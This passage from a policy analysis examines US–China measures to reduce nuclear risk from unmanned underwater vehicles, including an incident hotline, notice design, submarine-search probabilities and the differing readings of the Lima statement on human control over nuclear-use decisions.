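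Lonergan classes the channel as a confidence-building measure because it involves no enforcement or verification and does not limit either country's AI. She compares it to Cold War measures but warns that today's rivalry and technology pose new problems. Ashford (2021) recounts in *Build cooperation cycles not security spirals* that the Cold War measures began small, after the crises over Berlin and Cuba, with steps such as the telephone hotline. According to The Watch, an American military journal, Washington used its line to Moscow in 1967 to explain fleet movements in the Mediterranean that the Soviets might have mistaken for hostile ones. A message about a stray UUV would serve much the same purpose.

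The Soviet–American agreement of September 1971 is an even closer precedent. It requires each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and risk war. But Washington and Moscow both feared a surprise attack, so each had a reason to reassure the other. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University, whom Freeman and McFarland quote, thinks Beijing puts secrecy and its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance.

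Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a hotline between the two militaries for AI incidents. If an AI system did something unexpected, its government could use the line to say that the action was accidental, unauthorised or not yet explained, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Jiang was worried mainly about automated cyber exchanges, and neither government has publicly endorsed the idea. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) recommends a more modest step, adding AI-caused emergencies to the two countries' existing crisis protocols and exercises.

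A military hotline should cover every kind of failure in unmanned craft. In the first hours, operators rarely know whether software, a broken aerial or jamming is to blame. If they have to establish that AI caused the failure before using the hotline, they will call too late.

### Designing the notice

UUVs spend most of their time out of contact, so a lost link cannot be the trigger for a warning. A missed scheduled contact is more useful. But if a navy has 40 UUVs at sea and each misses one contact a month, reporting every miss would produce 40 notices a month, and the officers receiving them would soon stop paying attention. A workable rule might require a notice when a craft is six hours overdue and could have come within 50 nautical miles of the other country's coast, or when there is any sign of a collision. An armed craft should have a much shorter time limit.

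Among VOA's experts, Chan expects the incident channel to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, so a warning about a vessel at sea would often come after the event. Triolo pointed out that each government must first require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. Navies have the same problem with contractors. A contractor's operators would have to tell the fleet within minutes for the fleet to tell the other government within an hour.

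A reasonable deadline for the first notice is one hour after the first sign of trouble. The sender will know very little by then, but if it waits for an investigation, the other side will have formed its own explanation. A second notice should follow within about six hours, even if there is nothing new to report.

The notice should go to a duty officer at a naval or defence command centre rather than a minister. Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks whom Freeman and McFarland cite, proposes a text line on which the recipient can acknowledge a message without formally replying. The first Washington–Moscow hotline also carried text, partly to give people time to read and think. A Chinese duty officer can confirm receipt without speaking for the government, which removes one of the main reasons for silence. The officer would still need a standing order to do so, and the two sides should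 exchange the wording of these orders when they set up the line.

Sisson thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. The same should apply to any collision that may involve a submarine, because the sender cannot know what kind of submarine it was.

A first notice needs to include the time and place, the size of the craft, whether it carries weapons, what its operators have lost control of and what the sender's other forces will do next. It can leave out the craft's mission, its sensors and the details of the fault. The sender shouldn't ask whether the recipient had a submarine nearby, since any answer would reveal sensitive information. Triolo expects that how long the AI incident channel lasts will depend on how well it protects such information, and the same would be true of a naval line.

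Both sides also need to know that a notice is genuine. A third country or a hacker could forge one to hide an attack or start a quarrel. The two navies could exchange codes in person and send notices as numbered, coded texts, which are harder to fake than a voice on the telephone. The sender's defence attaché could also confirm each notice separately at the other side's ministry.

Regular test messages take little effort and directly address the problem of unanswered calls. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, a California non-profit, argues for regular contact. The operators of the Washington–Moscow hotline have long exchanged test messages every hour. Even monthly tests would probably expose an unreliable duty desk within a year. A desk that failed to answer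 one message in five would have only about a 7 per cent chance of passing 12 tests in a row. Good results in quiet months would not prove that the desk would answer during a dispute over Taiwan, but they would rule out a broken machine or an untrained officer as the cause of silence.

### A collision by the clock

In a hypothetical accident south of Hainan, an unarmed American UUV is due to surface and report by satellite at midnight, Beijing time, on a winter night. A fault keeps it underwater, and it strays off its route. At 03:00 it strikes a submerged Chinese submarine. Officials in Beijing are asleep, and it is 14:00 the previous day in Washington. At 03:40 the UUV's emergency system brings it to the surface, where a beacon starts transmitting.

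| Time after the collision | The American operators | The submarine's crew | Chinese naval headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Know that the UUV is three hours overdue, but not that it has hit anything | Have felt a blow and are checking for flooding; the cause could be a wreck, another submarine or a weapon | Knows nothing |
| 1 hour | Know that the UUV is on the surface, damaged and off its route | Know that the damage is slight, but may stay silent in case somebody is hunting them | May have a short report of an impact, or nothing |
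| 6 hours | Have the UUV's recorded data, and suspect that it hit a submarine | Have surfaced and found scrapes and foreign paint | Has the crew's report and the American notice, and perhaps the UUV itself |

The UUV was not yet six hours overdue at the time of the collision, so no notice was due. An earlier one would probably not have prevented the accident, because headquarters cannot easily reach a submerged boat. Its value would have been to the people ashore who had to interpret the crew's report. Once the beacon shows damage, the Americans have an hour, and at 04:00 they send this:

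> At 03:40 Beijing time a US Navy unmanned underwater vehicle surfaced at the position below. It is damaged, and we do not know the cause. It had been out of contact since midnight and had left its planned route. It carries no weapons. We did not order it to approach any vessel. A US ship will arrive at about 10:00 to recover it. Please acknowledge. We will send an update by 09:00.

Every sentence in the notice is true as far as the sender knows, but the notice could still mislead. If the submarine has reported the impact, Chinese officers may think the Americans are only pretending not to know the cause. They may also notice that the notice gives the wrong position, one that differs from the crew's report, because in a 2-knot current the UUV would have drifted 1.3 nautical miles in the 40 minutes before it surfaced. The notice should have mentioned the drift.

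If the submarine's crew has stayed silent, Chinese headquarters would learn that a damaged American craft had surfaced in the submarine's patrol area. Headquarters could not immediately contact the crew, and someone there might conclude that the Americans had sunk the submarine. The recovery ship would add to the danger if Chinese officers thought it was coming to attack again, so it should wait at a distance until Beijing acknowledges the notice.

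By 09:00 the American analysts suspect that the UUV hit a submarine. Saying so would reveal how much the UUV recorded and put pressure on Beijing to confirm where its submarines patrol. They could instead report that the craft "hit a large moving object" and not ask Beijing for anything. Beijing may not have replied to the first notice by then. In 2001, Prueher waited twelve hours for a reply after his call.

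The reverse case would be a harder test of the arrangement. If a Chinese UUV struck an American submarine near Guam, a duty officer in Beijing would have an hour to admit that a Chinese craft was there. No officer would do this without prior authority, and if Beijing did not grant that authority, the memorandum would be of little use to Washington.

### Can a notice cover for a deliberate act?

A government could order its UUV to ram a submarine and then send a notice blaming a fault, so the other government may suspect that such a notice is false. When the Chinese foreign ministry called the balloon's flight an accident, the Pentagon had already made the balloon public. American officials said that it was there to spy, and the United States shot it down despite the ministry's explanation.

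A notice is only weak evidence of an accident. Suppose, using invented figures, that one collision in ten is deliberate, and that the owner sends a notice after 90 per cent of accidents and 60 per cent of deliberate acts. A notice would then lower the probability that the collision was deliberate from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent, while its absence would raise it to about 31 per cent. Once notices become routine, silence is therefore stronger evidence than a notice. Silence can also mislead, because the owner may not know about the collision. In the hypothetical accident, the Americans did not know for 40 minutes that anything had hit their craft.

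Sending a false notice can also hurt the sender. The government has to state in writing when and where the failure happened and what went wrong, and the other side can check this against its own sonar and radar records or against the wreck. A second "accident" near the same base would be much harder to explain. These risks would not deter a government that meant to start a war with the collision, since it would need the other side to hesitate for only a few hours. The memorandum should therefore state that a notice does not oblige the recipient to hold back. The recipient could then move its submarines or send ships to the scene while it checks the sender's account.

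## How unmanned craft can endanger nuclear forces

Even a truthful notice about a stray UUV does not explain what it was doing near a submarine. If the craft was looking for SSBNs, the government that owns them may fear losing its ability to retaliate. A craft on a conventional task, such as cutting a seabed cable, can also damage equipment that the other government needs to control its nuclear forces. In either case, that government may disperse its forces, raise their alert level or give officers more authority to launch. Its rival may mistake these precautions for preparations to attack.

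### Searching for a submarine

To destroy an SSBN, an attacker has to detect it, identify it and track it until a weapon arrives. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out that mobile missiles and submarines survive largely because this is so hard. They thought conventional autonomous craft might one day shadow or attack SSBNs. In *Tides of Change*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Tong Zhao (2018) applied the idea to China. If foreign unmanned craft trailed a Chinese SSBN in a crisis, Beijing would have to decide how to respond to a conventional threat to a nuclear weapon.

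UUVs appeal to a navy that is short of submarines. The US Navy had 96 nuclear-powered attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 but only 50 in service in 2022, according to *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick 2025), a study of whether Chinese, Russian and American SSBNs can survive.

A simple calculation shows what a fleet of UUVs might achieve. Suppose each craft moves at 4 knots and detects any submarine within one nautical mile on either side, which gives it a detection width of 2 miles. In a day it travels 96 miles and sweeps 192 square nautical miles, so fifty craft sweep 9,600. They search at random in an area of 50,000 square nautical miles, roughly a twentieth of the South China Sea. The chance that they detect a particular submarine within the day is

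P = 1 − e^(−S/A)

where S is the area swept and A is the total area. Here S/A is 0.192, and P is about 17 per cent. The exponential comes from dividing the day into many short steps, each with a small chance of detection, and multiplying together the chances of missing the submarine every time. P never reaches 100 per cent, because craft that search at random cover some water more than once and miss some altogether.

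| Detection width (nautical miles) | Chance of detection in one day | Days needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 62 |
| 1 | 9% | 31 |
| 2 | 17% | 16 |
| 4 | 32% | 8 |
| 10 | 62% | 3 |

If each craft searched a strip 2 miles wide and their paths never overlapped, the fifty craft could sweep the whole area in 5.2 days. A random search would take three times as long to cover 95 per cent of the area, the same ratio that Stefanick gives.

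Doubling the detection width has the same effect as doubling the number of craft, and ocean conditions can change the width by more than a factor of two. *Climate change may make it harder to spot submarines* (2025), a summary of a study of warming oceans, describes a submarine in the Bay of Biscay that a navy could once detect at 60 kilometres but in future only at 20. In the Sea of Japan, the distance would grow from 10 kilometres to 45. These figures assume the worst case for warming and are far longer than the one mile in the earlier example. Detection range also depends on the sonar and on how much noise the submarine makes, so only the navies know which row of the table applies to a Chinese submarine.

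The formula leaves out false alarms. If each craft reported one false contact every five days, the fifty would report ten a day, compared with an average of 0.19 genuine detections of a single submarine. About 98 per cent of the reports would be wrong, and somebody would have to check every one. The formula also treats the submarine as stationary. If the submarine moved at 4 knots on random courses, it would meet the searchers more often, and the daily chance of detection would rise to about 22 per cent. But a crew that heard the UUVs could avoid them, and the defending navy could remove them.

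After a UUV detects a submarine, an attacker still has to reach it. If an aircraft arrives six hours after the UUV's report, a submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere within an area of 2,800 square nautical miles. The UUV would have to follow it, and Stefanick doubts that UUVs will manage this reliably in the next decade or two. Passive sonar, which only listens, gives the direction of a sound but not its distance. A single UUV must manoeuvre to work out the distance, so it has to be faster and more agile than the submarine while staying quiet. Several UUVs could compare bearings instead, but their messages might reveal their presence.

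China's largest prototypes may weaken part of that argument. *China's Undersea Strategy* (Horowitz 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, lists their claimed speed as 37 kilometres an hour and their claimed range as 18,500 kilometres. But even if they could sustain that speed over their full range, they would be loud and would run out of fuel after about 21 days, while an American SSBN patrol usually lasts more than two months.

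A navy can avoid searching for submarines by waiting outside their base. American submarines often followed Soviet SSBNs from port during the Cold War. Ten UUVs in a line, each with a 2-mile detection width, would cover a 20-mile exit. Unmanned craft could threaten China's six SSBNs most near their bases, since all six leave from a few known places. But those waters are also where China can most easily place sensors and patrol vessels to find the UUVs.

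American SSBNs are much harder to find. Stefanick says they can operate in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Even if the search area were only ten million square kilometres, the same fifty UUVs would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of detecting a given boat in a day. A navy would need about 2,900 UUVs to raise that chance to 17 per cent.

If four SSBNs were in the 50,000-square-mile area, the fifty craft would have a 54 per cent chance of detecting at least one on any given day, but only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of detecting all four. A government that keeps finding UUVs near its submarines may therefore become alarmed long before its rival could disarm it.

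### Whether submarines are becoming easier to find

Recent technical studies mostly predict that well-hidden submarines will stay hidden. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, AI, sensors in space and advanced acoustics. He found that only AI that processes passive sonar data offered a real improvement, and that the improvement was gradual. He found no meaningful near-term threat to SSBN forces that are survivable today. Because this finding is limited to forces that are already survivable, it is more reassuring for the United States than for China.

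Stefanick expects the SSBNs of all three countries, including China, to remain reliable for at least 20 years, because a navy can install and maintain new sensors more easily near home than in distant waters. He describes a contest in which a hunter searches for an SSBN while the defender's sensors search for the hunter. If the defender's sensors make detections at a rate *a* and the hunter at a rate *b*, the chance that the defender makes the first detection is *a*/(*a* + *b*). A defender with three times the hunter's rate would detect first 75 per cent of the time. An SSBN that suspects it is being followed can also lead the follower past the defender's sensors. The argument is stronger against crewed submarines than against UUVs, because a navy that loses a cheap UUV can send another.

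Estimates of the Chinese boats' noise also conflict. American naval intelligence rated them louder than Russia's Akula-class submarines in 2009. Stefanick cites a Chinese source from the early 2000s that rated them about as noisy as the American Los Angeles class. A retired American intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the Chinese boats were not loud enough for the US Navy to be sure of finding them once a crisis began.

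Other writers expect searchers to eventually become able to find submarines despite efforts to hide them. *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian study from 2020, predicts that by the 2050s countermeasures will only lower the probability of detection "from very likely to likely". Baker (2024), in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, thinks UUVs that map the seabed and shadow ships could eventually expose American SSBNs. Part of the disagreement is about dates, since Stefanick's 20-year period ends in the mid-2040s. The rest is about whether methods of hiding submarines or finding them will improve faster, which no public experiment settles.

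China's "Transparent Ocean" programme is meant to link seabed sensors, buoys, ships, aircraft and satellites, and use AI to combine their data. Horowitz thinks a fully transparent ocean is unlikely because communicating under water is so difficult, and he notes that much of the work is still at the research stage. But he expects the network to threaten American submarines over time, especially in narrow waters such as the Taiwan Strait.

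Many of the more dramatic claims about detecting submarines rest on laboratory work. Horowitz mentions Chinese researchers who tested a quantum magnetic sensor on a drone, but a navy would need a huge network of such sensors to track submarines. CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* advises scepticism about quantum radar as a "submarine killer". *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026) revisits detecting particles from a submarine's reactor, an idea that JASON, a scientific group that advises the US government, had judged unpromising. According to The Guardian, much of what has been announced in this field is speculative and most of it comes from China.

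Cote (2019) gives negotiators three useful questions: whose submarines are at risk, who is hunting them, and where? An American ballistic-missile submarine in the open Pacific is safe from any fleet of unmanned underwater vehicles that either side could plausibly build in the next few years. A Chinese one leaving Hainan may be at risk, though Chinese aircraft and ships would be there to protect it.

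### Damage to warning and communications

A craft on a conventional mission can threaten nuclear forces without going near a submarine. Specialists call military equipment "entangled" when it serves both conventional and nuclear forces, or when an attack on one kind of force could endanger the other. *Reducing the Risks of Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Zhao and Li, 2018), a Carnegie Endowment paper, urged China, Russia and the United States to deal with this danger without waiting for political relations to improve. It describes how the United States might attack communications or early-warning radars to win a conventional war, and how the other side could mistake the strikes for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

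UUVs could endanger nuclear forces by cutting seabed cables. During a fight over Taiwan, an American UUV might cut a cable in the South China Sea to stop China from tracking American attack submarines. The same cable may connect the sensors used to guard Chinese SSBNs. Chinese officers ashore would lose the sensors one after another and could not tell whether the Americans wanted a safe route for their own submarines or a clear path to the SSBNs. According to Horowitz, the Chinese navy also wants its UUVs to attack cables and sensor networks.

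Attacks on submarine communications are a more direct concern. Navies send orders to submerged SSBNs from large shore stations at very low frequencies, which can reach an antenna some metres below the surface. A conventional drone strike on such a station, perhaps to cut off attack submarines, would also cut off SSBNs that receive orders from it. Drones could also hit a coastal radar that both guides anti-ship missiles and helps confirm missile warnings. Chinese leaders would then have less information in the few minutes they have to judge whether an attack is real.

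Someone cut the cables of a Norwegian undersea surveillance network in 2021 and was not identified in public reports. No government is known to have put nuclear forces on alert over the loss, which happened in peacetime. In a war, the same damage would look much more like preparation for an attack.

Horowitz argues that uncertainty about where undersea craft are and what they carry can make an opponent more cautious. That is plausible before a war, when a commander can safely wait, but less reassuring once fighting has started, when officers who have lost their sensors may think they will lose their submarines if they wait.

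### How a worried government might respond

The simplest response for a government that expects an attack on its bases is to disperse its forces by sending ballistic missile submarines to sea and moving mobile missiles out of their garrisons. This protects the forces but looks threatening, because a government preparing to strike first would do the same. The choice is especially awkward for China because satellites can see its submarines in port, but a submarine that leaves has to pass any craft waiting outside.

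Raising the alert level is itself risky. The Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness in 1983 in response to the NATO exercise Able Archer, according to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025). Nobody had attacked Soviet forces, so a government can evidently do this on suspicion alone. The episode also shows that a higher alert need not lead to war.

Delegating launch authority is the most dangerous of these responses at sea. A submarine that stays deep and silent to escape pursuers is harder to reach with orders. If leaders fear losing contact, they may let the captain launch under certain conditions. Zhao warned in a 2018 report that some ways of running China's force would raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. China's leaders are reluctant to give up control of warheads, which makes delegation less likely but also makes the force more dependent on communications that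 an enemy might cut.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue that the more a state fears losing its ability to retaliate, the more attractive risky forms of autonomy become. Such a state might automate more of its early warning to save time, the transmission of launch orders in case its leaders are killed, or even the launch itself. It might also turn to nuclear-armed unmanned craft. A state that trusts its submarines to survive has less reason to accept software that could misread a warning.

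The paper's argument is about incentives, and it does not count how many states have behaved this way. The paper also argues that good automation could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time, and that cautious bureaucracies are unlikely to be the first to use machine learning for such work. Still, its reasoning gives Washington a selfish motive for restraint. American craft that make Beijing doubt its SSBNs could push China towards faster and more automated land-based missile systems, which can reach the United States.

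Each side's precautions can also prompt the other to take more. Zhao's *Tides of Change* describes how American anti-submarine operations might pressure Beijing to reconsider its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. China's rivals would then have a stronger reason to hunt its SSBNs, which would confirm Beijing's original fear.

### How each side sees the balance at sea

Chinese specialists worry that the United States wants to be able to destroy their SSBNs. They can quote the head of US Pacific Command, who told Congress in 2018 that an armed Chinese SSBN would be "an important strategic capability that must be countered". Stefanick notes that the commander could have meant missile defence, anti-submarine operations or both. In 1986 the US Navy openly planned to attack Soviet SSBNs during a conventional war. Its recent published strategies do not emphasise such attacks, but Chinese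 planners cannot be sure that its practice has changed as much.

According to Horowitz, the Chinese navy's internal documents describe its crewed submarines as already highly vulnerable to American undersea surveillance. Stefanick quotes a Chinese technical study of the Miyako Strait, a main route from the East China Sea to the Pacific. The study credits one array there with "the best submarine detection capability deployed by the United States and Japan".

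*Tides of Change* warns that China may think the US Navy is hunting its SSBNs when it is hunting its attack submarines. The Navy has strong conventional reasons to look for the attack submarines, which could sink its carriers, but the same sensors and UUVs would also find SSBNs.

American officials worry mainly about how fast China's whole nuclear force is growing and how little Beijing explains about it. Hui Zhang (2026) reports in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that the arsenal has more than doubled since 2019 and that the Pentagon expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. Many in Washington see this as a rush to parity with the United States. Zhang finds a different explanation in Chinese sources, which suggest that China's strategy has stayed the same, but its leaders now see a different main adversary and have sized the force accordingly.

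Official Chinese statements give little detail for testing either view. In a November 2025 white paper, Beijing promised to keep its nuclear capabilities "at the minimum level required for national security", while American intelligence says China has put missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases, according to Liang (2026) of the Arms Control Association. Filling the silos is consistent with the promise if the minimum has risen, but Beijing has not said what the minimum is.

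Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* summarises an essay in which Zhao says that even many senior Chinese officials and experts do not know their government's nuclear strategy. He attributes the nuclear buildup largely to a belief that China's apparent weakness encouraged American assertiveness. If he is right, American operations near Hainan would strengthen the case for more warheads.

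*Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao's Carnegie paper of September 2026, traces the nuclear relationship to "widening perception gaps rather than deliberate strategic design". A negotiator needs to decide how far to believe this. If each government has misread the other, explaining what their craft are doing could reduce the danger. But if the US Navy does want the option of sinking Chinese SSBNs, or Beijing does want parity, better explanations will mostly confirm the other side's fears. Both could be partly true, which is a reason to ask for changes in conduct as well as explanations.

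### Restraint near SSBN patrol areas

The most direct agenda item would be a promise not to send unmanned underwater craft to search for or follow ballistic-missile submarines (SSBNs) in certain waters. This would address the fear behind dispersing forces and delegating launch authority, while leaving both navies free to operate elsewhere.

China could refuse to name a protected area because doing so would reveal where its submarines patrol. According to the search formula, fifty UUVs searching the entire South China Sea, roughly a million square nautical miles, would have about a 1 per cent daily chance of detecting a given submarine. If China named a patrol area of 50,000 square miles, anyone who broke the promise and searched there with the same number of UUVs would have a 17 per cent chance. China could name a much larger area to hide the real one, but the United States would then see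 this as an attempt to close international waters.

Washington has other reasons to refuse. Chinese attack submarines could use the protected area as a refuge, and the United States would give up one of its main advantages in a war over Taiwan. The promise would also imply that the United States accepts China's ability to retaliate, which Beijing has long wanted it to acknowledge. Neither navy could easily verify that the other's UUVs had stayed away.

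A narrower rule could cover the approaches to bases, whose locations are already public. In the territorial sea, which extends 12 nautical miles from the coast, the law of the sea requires foreign underwater vehicles to travel on the surface and show their flag. As a starting point, the two sides could agree to keep their unmanned underwater craft at least 30 miles from the places where the other's SSBNs reach open water. Measuring the distance from the bases would be lopsided, because the American base at Bangor lies deep inside Puget Sound, where Chinese craft could not legally go without surfacing.

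The US Navy would lose more from this rule than China would, because trailing is easiest at a base exit. In return, it could ask China to keep its very large UUVs away from the American west coast and to allow MMCA talks to cover what both navies do near Hainan. The rule should apply only in peacetime, because neither government would believe a promise to leave submarines alone in a war, and including one would make the rest of the text less credible.

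### No interference with nuclear command and control

A second item would commit both sides not to use unmanned craft to damage or jam the other's NC3. American and Chinese specialists have already written together about a related problem, cyber threats to nuclear command, in *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021). The paper was unofficial, but it shows that experts from both countries can discuss the subject without disclosing how their own systems work.

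Governments would find it hard to promise not to attack the cables and radio stations that carry nuclear orders. An attacker could use a list of protected sites to choose targets, and anything missing from the list might look like a permitted target. To protect an ordinary military cable, either side could also claim that it carried nuclear orders. The US and Chinese navies both want to be able to cut each other's communications in a conventional war, so both have a reason to keep the promise vague or avoid it.

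The two governments could begin by naming installations too large to hide, such as early-warning radars and the shore stations that transmit to submarines. Satellites already photograph these, so naming them would reveal little beyond their nuclear role. For cables, a duty to notify may be more realistic than a ban. A 1971 Soviet–American agreement required each side to tell the other at once if it saw signs of interference with its missile-warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar rule would let Beijing report that a seabed sensor line had failed and ask whether an American craft was nearby, without explaining what the line was for.

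### An exchange of threat perceptions

The two sides could most easily agree to discuss what each finds threatening. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* observes that experts in both countries watch the other side's weapons closely but are "less sensitive to changes within their own countries". An American who regards a US UUV off Hainan as routine may not have considered how he would react to a Chinese one off Washington State.

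In such talks, delegates easily fall into reading out official positions, especially if the Chinese delegates have not been told their government's strategy. The two sides could avoid this by responding to the same short list of written scenarios. One might be a UUV found 20 miles from a submarine base, and another might be the loss of two seabed cables in one night during a crisis. Each delegation would say what it would suspect, what it would want to know within six hours and which actions by the other side would make matters worse. It would not have to say where its submarines were or what it would do next.

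Beijing may still refuse. *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao 2024) reports that Chinese officials say the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before they take on nuclear issues. The Shenzhen declaration's promise of dialogue on nuclear risks makes that position harder to maintain. Chinese officials may also fear that describing what alarms them will show the United States how to put pressure on them. American officials could have the same fear, and some will expect China to use the session to complain about reconnaissance.

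This item should nevertheless come first, because the answers would show whether the other two are worth negotiating. If Chinese officers say that UUVs outside Longpo worry them more than anything in the open sea, a rule for base approaches would be worth a significant American concession. If they are more worried about missile defence or American missiles on land, the US Navy would give up useful surveillance under such a rule for very little in return.

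## What human control over nuclear command means to each government

A government that doubts whether its submarines would survive an attack has a reason to hand more of its warning and launch procedures to software. The only position the United States and China share on the limits of such automation is the one-sentence Lima statement. Each government published it in its own account of the meeting rather than in a joint document, and the accounts differ.

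### The Lima sentence in English and Chinese

In the White House readout, Biden and Xi affirm "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In a separate sentence, they stress the need to consider the risks and to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese spokesperson's account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024), uses the same wording on nuclear weapons and nearly the same wording on military AI.

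Two reports on the meeting by Xinhua, China's state news agency, leave out military AI altogether. One is a Chinese-language report by its journalists Han and Yang. The other is a long English report, which appears on an official website as China's Ministry of Commerce's *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024). A much shorter Xinhua item, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), refers to the need for human control, "instead of AI", over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua added the quoted words itself.

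The Chinese sentence, 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, most naturally means that humans should continue to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It could also mean that the two sides should keep to a decision that humans control the use of nuclear weapons, which would cover carrying out an order as well as giving it. The ministry's English version makes the first meaning much more likely. Still, anyone who builds on Lima should settle the Chinese text as carefully as the English, since Chinese officers will work from the Chinese.

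Neither government has defined "human control" or explained where "the decision" begins. The sentence has no legal force, because in it the two leaders only affirm a need and do not take on an obligation. It does not mention unmanned craft, sensors or verification. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, wrote in Mint that counting algorithms and working out what each one can do is much harder than counting missiles.

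Except in Xinhua's short item, the sentence does not mention AI, although the surrounding text does. A government could therefore reasonably apply the sentence to older automation, such as a device that launches missiles when it stops receiving signals from headquarters.

### More than a year of negotiation

The Biden administration, with Britain and France, first committed to human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In February 2023 it put similar language into a proposed declaration on military AI. It removed this language that November so that other states would not refuse to sign, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) describes the Lima sentence as an echo of the three-country text, but the Lima sentence covers much less.

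Biden and Xi did not pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command when they met in California that same month, though the press had predicted they would. The two sides also did not agree to hold formal talks, and Biden's aides said only that Sullivan would keep discussing the matter with Wang Yi.

China came close to the American position in March 2024, when its UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that "relevant weapon systems" should be under human control at all times, but he did not say that these included nuclear weapons. Jeremy Chan, an analyst, thought Beijing agreed with Washington but might hold back because of other disputes (quoted in GZERO Media, *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*). On 2 May the State Department's Paul Dean publicly asked China and Russia to match the Western pledge (Torode, 2024, *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control*). The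 White House disclosed that China had refused to commit (GZERO Media, *China's nuclear noncommitment*).

Sullivan says the delay happened because Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk and because an agreement with Washington would separate Beijing from Moscow, which had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. Lawfare adds that the United States was offering only what it had already promised. Beijing may also have valued the idea less because a rival proposed it, a tendency psychologists call reactive devaluation.

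The Council on Foreign Relations argues that Beijing would treat any agreement to limit its AI as arms control. It adds that Washington and Moscow learned to value arms control agreements from the Cuban missile crisis, and that Chinese leaders never lived through anything like it.

In September 2024 a summit in Seoul on military AI adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action", which asked states to keep human control and involvement for "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China did not sign, Fortune (2024) reported. Two months later Xi accepted the Lima sentence, which covers only the decision to use them. NPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024) noted that China had never made such a statement before. The narrower wording may explain why China accepted it. The forum may also have mattered, because China has endorsed neither of the main texts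 from the Western-backed summits on military AI.

### Statements since Lima

The Lima meeting did not lead to regular talks. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a general area for cooperation, but the two presidents did not discuss it in depth. Nothing had followed by May 2026, according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), which urged Trump to let working-level experts decide what human control means in practice. That same month, Chatham House suggested that the two presidents reaffirm the Lima commitment.

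On 24 September 2026, the day of the Washington summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi told the crowd at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI's development "always under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) reported that during the talks he called on both sides to maintain human control over AI technologies.

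Lonergan treats the corresponding line in the Chinese readout, that "AI must be kept under human control", as an echo of Lima. The passages she quotes from the American readout concern the new dialogue and the incident channel. Xi's line, however, is about control over a technology, whereas the Lima sentence is about control over a decision. A government could supervise every AI model it owns and still let a simple automatic device launch its missiles.

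Bessent's remark about human judgment on 10 November, reported by The Straits Times, was about advanced models, as Xi's was, so it is poor evidence of a nuclear commitment. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent also described an understanding on military decisions, which would presumably include nuclear ones. But that understanding rests only on his description of a conversation, and the headlines differed on whether humans must be "involved" or "in charge".

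The Trump administration does not appear to have repeated the Lima wording, but has not disowned it. The American military has continued to repeat an older and broader promise.

### American and Chinese commitments

The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keeping a person "in the loop" for every action that is "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending nuclear use. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, repeated this commitment to Congress in March 2025, two months into Trump's second term. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a survey for SIPRI, reports his testimony. It also notes that the administration published no nuclear posture review in 2025, which makes it harder to tell whether the policy is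 changing.

In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The section lists the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from commanders and "the principle of requiring positive human actions" when forces carry out the president's decision. These safeguards mostly concern what happens after the president decides. The act does not mention the warning that reaches the president beforehand, so the 2022 review goes further on that point. The section is a statement of policy and carries no penalty. A stricter bill of 2023, which never became law, would have barred federal money for any nuclear launch by an autonomous weapon without "meaningful human control".

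The Pentagon uses a looser standard for conventional weapons. Its January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and avoids the word "loop". Michael Horowitz, who helped to draft it, says the word wrongly suggests that a person supervises a weapon until impact. A State Department advisory board also urged the government to resist the phrase "human control" for such weapons, because people do not directly supervise many guided munitions after launch. American officials therefore use "control" for nuclear weapons and "judgment" for conventional ones such as armed drones.

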